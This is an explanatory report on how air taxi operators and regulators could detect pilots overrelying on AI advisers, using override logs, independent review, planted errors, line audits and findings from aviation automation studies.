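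The skills an operator needs to question the AI adviser fade. If engineers fix its most common faults, errors also become rarer, which gives the operator less reason to suspect the next one.

### When the system changes too

An update can make the model more accurate and still increase the number of errors that pilots miss. Suppose the old version of the adviser shows ten false CLEARs in 100,000 approaches, eight of them in low sun. Pilots have learned to expect errors in low sun, so they miss only 10% of the false CLEARs there but 60% of the others. On average, two go uncaught. The new version shows only six false CLEARs in the same number of approaches, one in low sun and five in rain. If pilots keep their old habits, about three go uncaught. An authority that compared only the accuracy of the two versions would judge the update an improvement.

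An AI system's operating conditions can change after approval even if its model does not. A vertiport may repaint its pad or buy trolleys of a different colour, and the system's camera may age. EASA warned in its September 2026 conference paper that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality and model updates.

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA asks applicants to identify the in-service data they need to record (objective SA-02). They should also set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance to check that their design assumptions still hold (SA-03). EASA's examples include near misses and operating conditions that drift from those the designers assumed. The expectation that a pilot will inspect the pad and climb away is also a design assumption. SA-03 could cover it as worded, but EASA does not list it as an example. EASA's 2026 questions for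 authorities mention data drift and misuse after deployment, but not users who have stopped checking.

AI traffic detection may offer the first chance to go further. According to CAPA, EASA's AI programme manager said that continuous safety assessment would support such a system once it was in service. That assessment could cover the pilots' responses as well as the software.

### Which signals reveal overreliance

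Suppose the adviser shows CLEAR, the pilot lands without inspecting the pad, and the rotors pass a metre from a trolley. She has overrelied on the adviser, but nobody is hurt and perhaps nobody notices. The company is much more likely to detect this from some of its available signals than from others.

| Signal | What it contains | Would it reveal this landing? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Accidents and other events that people must report by law | No, unless somebody saw how close the rotors came |
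| Voluntary reports | What a pilot noticed and chose to describe | Only if she saw the trolley and reported it |
| Flight data | Position, speed, control inputs and automation modes | Not alone, because the landing looks normal |
| Override and acceptance logs | The adviser's mark and the pilot's action | Only if someone also checks the camera recording |
| Line observations | What a trained observer sees on a sample of ordinary flights | Probably not, but they could reveal a habit of skipping inspections |
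| Recurrent simulator checks | How a pilot responds to a set scenario | No, but they could show whether she accepts a false CLEAR there |

To find overreliance that caused no incident, the company needs both a record of what the pilot did and an independent record of whether the AI was right. Line observations come next, because they can reveal that pilots have stopped checking the AI before it gives a wrong output. Airlines use them in the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), in which trained observers fly on randomly sampled flights. The Flight Deck Automation Working Group valued these audits because they represent normal operations, which accident reports and voluntary reports do not. But a pilot may well inspect the pad more carefully with an observer aboard, and in a four-passenger air taxi the observer takes up one of the passenger seats.

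Voluntary reports are better at explaining why something happened, but they cannot show how often it happens, because pilots have many reasons to report or stay silent. They also depend on confidentiality. The working group had trouble obtaining airlines' voluntary reports after lawyers used such material in a civil lawsuit, and manufacturers said that fear of product liability made them reluctant to share information about design weaknesses. A pilot with 20 colleagues at an air taxi company would be easy to identify even if her report omitted her name.

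Simulator checks have a different weakness. Trainers told the group that the manoeuvres pilots must fly by hand in checks were well known and repetitive, and might not measure underlying skill. If every annual check included a false CLEAR, pilots would soon expect it.

### A falling override rate

A company can automatically calculate the override rate, the share of outputs that pilots reject, but the rate is hard to interpret as a measure of reliance. This is true of EASA's radio-frequency suggestion system, which proposes a frequency for the pilot to check and accept.

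Suppose the system makes 10,000 suggestions in its first month of service and pilots reject 120. A year later, they reject 80 out of 10,000 in a month. The table gives three explanations for the drop, with invented numbers.

| | Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Total overrides | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 20 |
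| Later, if the AI has improved | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| Later, if pilots check less | 100 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Later, if pilots have stopped rejecting right suggestions | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The override rate falls from 1.2% to 0.8% in all three cases, but the number of wrong frequencies that pilots accept halves in one, rises to 2.5 times its earlier level in another and stays the same in the third. A manager who saw only the log could report any of the three cases as growing confidence in the product.

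Reviewing only the overrides would take little work but could mislead. Half of them would be justified if the AI had improved, compared with five in eight if pilots had begun checking less, so reduced checking, the more dangerous case, would look slightly better.

### Independent review and planted errors

The company has to look at the suggestions that pilots accepted. Reviewers could take a random sample of 2,000, listen to the controller recordings and write down each frequency without seeing the system's suggestion. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 17 hours. The reviewers would find about ten wrong suggestions if checking had lapsed, but only about two if the AI had improved. Under the third explanation they would find about four, which is hard to tell from two, but all 80 overrides would prove justified.

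This works because the system is wrong fairly often. With one false CLEAR in 10,000 approaches, a sample of 2,000 landings would contain 0.2 on average. An operator would have to check the system's mark for every landing against an independent source, such as a laser scan from the vertiport. The operator with 100 pilots would find its 40 or so false marks a year and could count how many pilots had followed them. That would measure overreliance directly, though one year's count would be too small to show a modest change.

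Planting errors measures overreliance faster because the result does not depend on how often the AI makes real mistakes. The system occasionally shows a deliberately wrong output, and the company records whether the pilot rejects it. Of 100 pilots each given one wrong frequency, about 20 would accept it if they checked as carefully as in the first month, and about 50 if their checking had lapsed as in the table. Airport security already uses this method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards.

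Unlike a bag on a screener's belt, an aircraft at 150 feet cannot wait while the pilot finds out whether a mark was planted. A planted false CLEAR could cause a collision, so the hazard assessment would have to cover the feature separately, including the case in which the software fails to withdraw the mark. A pilot sees a real false CLEAR about 0.4 times a year, and one planted mark a year would raise the total to 1.4. She might then check more carefully, as people did in a 1993 study when the automation's reliability varied, but she might also reject more correct marks. If managers used the results to discipline pilots, pilots would probably file fewer voluntary reports.

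These objections seem decisive for the pad, so planted errors there belong in the simulator. A wrong radio frequency during cruise is better suited to testing in flight, if the system corrects it before tuning the radio and the pilots have agreed to the tests and face no penalty for missing the error. Even then, the test would take some of a busy pilot's attention.

### What airline data revealed in 2013

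In 1996, the FAA studied how crews interact with automation. The 2013 working group updated that study using accident and incident reports, LOSA observations and interviews, and produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations.

The study found that pilots routinely reduce risk in a system designed to rely on them to do so. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had entered it in the flight management system. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 20% of normal flights and were a factor in 15% of the accidents. Neogi and colleagues' figures on major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes also come from this study.

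In one of the group's examples, both engines of a Boeing 777 lost power at low height on approach to London Heathrow in 2008, an unprecedented situation. The crew kept the aircraft under control and the wings level until it hit the ground. In another, a software fault on a different 777 in 2005 let flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documentation gave the crew no specific guidance for the upset that followed.

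These cases do not give a success rate, because the group did not count every flight on which a pilot faced an unexpected failure. They show that pilots can recover from failures that designers did not foresee, so monitoring should cover this ability. The working group complained that very few data sources record what pilots do well. An override log combined with independent review would improve on this by recording each wrong output that a pilot caught.

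The same group also found that in roughly a quarter of the accidents it reviewed, pilots were overconfident in the automation, and some were reluctant to intervene. Investigators described the pilots as out of the control loop in more than half of the accidents. The group linked overreliance to the systems' high reliability, to airline policies that favoured automation and to pilots' lack of confidence in their own flying. These figures do not show how common overreliance is in service, because nobody knows on how many uneventful flights pilots relied on the automation just as heavily.

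The data also showed that a measure can distract from its purpose. After the 1996 study found confusion about which mode the autopilot was in, some airlines required pilots to call out every mode change. Yet mode selection errors were a factor in 27% of the accidents reviewed in 2013. Crews could make every call correctly and still be surprised, and some avoided confusion by working out in advance what a mode would do. Several airlines said they had emphasised the calls too much and the flight path too little. An air taxi company that counted only whether pilots said "pad clear" could make the same mistake.

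### What has been done since

Most of the response has been guidance. A paper for ICAO's Assembly lists FAA safety alerts on the roles of the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring (2015) and on proficiency in manual flight (2017). ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, addressed the 2013 findings in *Recommendation 16-10*, on flight path management policy. In a later recommendation, it said that the complexity of systems that process information for pilots makes it harder to notice when information is degraded, late or incomplete, and that pilots may lose skills and engagement. AI advisers raise a similar problem.

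The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) brings together guidance on flying manually, managing automated systems, monitoring by pilots and controlling the aircraft's energy. It is an advisory circular of recommended practices for airlines and on-demand operators, which include American air taxi companies. Some of its advice will not suit air taxis with one pilot, because there is no second person to monitor the first. EASA later revised its own safety bulletin to refer to the circular. The bulletin calls for a balance between using automation and maintaining manual skills, but its recommendations are not mandatory.

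*Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory from the Pan American regional safety group RASG-PA, reports that pilots flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight in flight data from three large airlines. Such limited practice is a warning sign for pilots' manual flying skills, but flight data do not measure how often pilots accept a wrong automated output.

### Starting where the benefit is greatest

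Neogi and colleagues argue that research cannot identify every question in advance, and that some gaps in knowledge may become apparent only after long service. New ways of sharing work between people and machines will therefore expose somebody to unknown risk. They propose introducing the technology first in operations where the people exposed have the most to gain, such as wildfire fighting and hurricane relief, and then extending it in stages. Developers should plan data collection at each stage so that they can detect problems before even a near miss occurs.

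There is a strong ethical argument that a family on a flooded roof may reasonably accept a risk that makes little sense for a passenger avoiding part of a taxi ride. But people in a disaster have little freedom to refuse, so the argument holds only if the aircraft improves their chances compared with a helicopter.

The proposal is weaker as a way to learn about reliance. Relief flights land on rough ground in smoke or rain, often with crews who expect trouble, and their pilots probably check more than a commuter pilot does on her twentieth landing of the day. There would also be few relief landings to learn from. An adviser that gives one false CLEAR in 10,000 approaches has only an 18% chance of giving any in 2,000 relief landings. Relief work could reveal confusing displays and unworkable procedures, but not how pilots gradually check less in routine service.

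Companies want to carry passengers much sooner, with launches planned for 2027 in Dubai and the United States. Neogi and colleagues warn that early enthusiasm can lead people to overestimate a technology's benefits and neglect its drawbacks. They also worry that this could make it harder to introduce later systems. That risk gives companies a commercial reason for caution, as EHang's delay after another aircraft's crash suggests.

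Starting with two aircraft, as planned in Dubai, limits the number of people at risk, but it does not follow NASA's principle, because passengers gain only convenience. If each aircraft made 20 landings a day on 300 days, there would be 12,000 landings in the first year. Pilots would see about one false CLEAR in that time, which is far too few to measure overreliance directly, but 12,000 landings would be plenty to show whether they still inspect the pad.

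The authority could use that evidence to control how fast the service grows. Before ticket sales begin, it could agree with the company on the share of landings that must include a full inspection, how to measure that share, and for how long, much like the thresholds and evaluation periods called for in SA-03. A company that fell short would be limited to two aircraft until it found out why its pilots had stopped doing full inspections.
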